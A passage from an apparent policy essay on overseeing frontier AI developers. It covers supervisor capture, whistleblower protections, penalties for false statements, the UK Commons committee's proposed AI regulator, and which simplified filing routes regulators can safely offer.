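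The main weakness is capture, because supervisors use a lot of judgment, spend their days with the company's staff, and may hope for a job there. This can happen quickly because the pool of AI policy experts is small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53 that Scott Singer led, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has moved to the California agency that receives developers' incident reports. None of these moves is improper, and the agency presumably needed Chen's knowledge, but a supervisor in the same small field will know which companies might be hiring.

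A government can require supervisors to take a break before joining a company they supervised, and it can move them between companies every few years. Both rules make recruitment harder, and rotation also loses some of the detailed knowledge that makes dedicated teams worthwhile. A second team that has not worked at the company could repeat a few reviews each year, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and this would lose less of that knowledge.

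### Whistleblowers and false statements

Employees may know things that no auditor would think to ask about, such as that a test was rushed or that a manager removed an awkward result. Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower reports and protections in their mandatory security regime for AI, but not in their voluntary or industry-run regimes, which rely more on outside assessors and routine reporting.

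It is difficult to get staff to speak about safety concerns. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had left over safety concerns. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, witnesses at the committee's hearings said that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives discouraged staff from raising the alarm. Someone who holds company shares may lose a lot of money by speaking, and a law against dismissal doesn't compensate them for that loss.

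California's advisers would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This is an easy improvement, since contractors do some of the testing and former employees have less to fear. Whistleblowers have relevant expertise and are hard for a company to capture as a group. But they report only what they happen to notice and are willing to disclose, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A regulator should use their reports to decide what to investigate.

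Penalties for false statements are meant to keep developers honest in their ordinary filings. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small for a large developer. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $42 million a month. If half of that comes from one model, a false statement that avoids a month's delay to the model protects about $21 million. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $100,000. Damage to the company's reputation might be a stronger deterrent, but it also depends on someone discovering the false statement.

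Regulators can detect false factual claims more easily than false opinions. California's rule excludes statements that are reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, and the threat of perjury in the chemical template was also poorly suited to sincere but wrong predictions. A regulator could almost never prove that "Our safeguards are robust" is false, but it could easily check "Testers made 400 attempts and 31 succeeded" against the logs, if the company has to keep them. The regulator should therefore ask for specific factual statements and make destroying the logs a separate offence.

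### The Commons committee's plan for Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has expert evaluators but no legal powers. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, praises the institute's testing. But the institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

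The report identifies ten gaps. Several concern evidence the state can't now obtain, including independent checks on safety claims, controls on models in internal use, and mandatory incident reports. Others concern the state's power to act on that evidence, such as by setting limits on acceptable risk or stopping a release. Developers told the committee that they wouldn't release an unsafe model, but the Society for Computers & Law notes that developers use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

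The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, block a release, or suspend a service. Developers of high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims, give evaluators meaningful access, and report near misses, including many incidents that California's definition leaves out.

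Separating the institute from the regulator has some advantages. Researchers can give an awkward technical opinion more freely if they don't also have to defend an enforcement decision in court, and companies may keep sharing early results with people who can't fine them. But the two public bodies would compete for the same few experts. If the regulator had to rely on the institute for every technical question, it might be formally independent but unable to challenge the evidence it received. It would need at least a small testing staff of its own.

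Jurisdiction is a bigger limit. The report acknowledges that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China. A British regulator could keep an American company's model off the British market, but it would have trouble stopping a training run in Texas. It would also have little control over a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The committee wants an international convention partly for this reason, though it doesn't want the government to wait for one.

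The government has so far taken a softer approach. 10 Downing Street's 1 December release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, proposes international agreement on four "guardrails", including quick incident reporting and independent experts who can check how developers manage risk. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, but companies can legally decline both.

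### Simplified routes that remain safe

A regulator that can't check everything can still offer shortcuts. For each shortcut, it should ask whether anyone besides the developer would tell officials if the filing were wrong.

| Simplified route | What officials rely on | Safe to offer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Template for named staff and incident contacts | Facts that officials can check with a phone call | Yes |
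| Reuse of a document filed with another regulator | A text they can compare with the original | Yes, if they still judge its contents |
| Lower tier for a small training run | Computing records, which a cloud provider may also hold | Mostly |
| More time between full plans | The developer's word that nothing important has changed | Only with regular data from inside the company |
| Lighter review of a model similar to an earlier one | The developer's comparison of test scores | Only with raw results and random full reviews |
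| Model changes agreed in advance | The developer's tests on each version | Only for small changes, with outsiders repeating some tests |
| Thinner risk report from a small developer | The developer's summary | No, if the model is near the frontier |

A company that rents its chips has invoices to support its computing records, but one that owns its data centres may have the only copy of its records. The regulator could let the first company certify its own figures and ask the second for an independent check.

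Random full reviews offer limited protection. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year for lighter review, two of them don't qualify, and the regulator picks four of the 20 at random for full review. The chance that it picks at least one of the two is 37 percent. If a full review catches such a model 70 percent of the time, the chance of catching at least one is about 26 percent. Picking ten models would raise that to about 58 percent, but would use up much of the time the lighter route is meant to save.

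The regulator can do better by choosing some of the models itself. It could still select a few at random, so that no developer can be sure of avoiding a check, and then select those with the largest score increases, the newest tools or a whistleblower's complaint. The chemical officials did something similar when they picked 158 sites for reassessment from tens of thousands of old filings.
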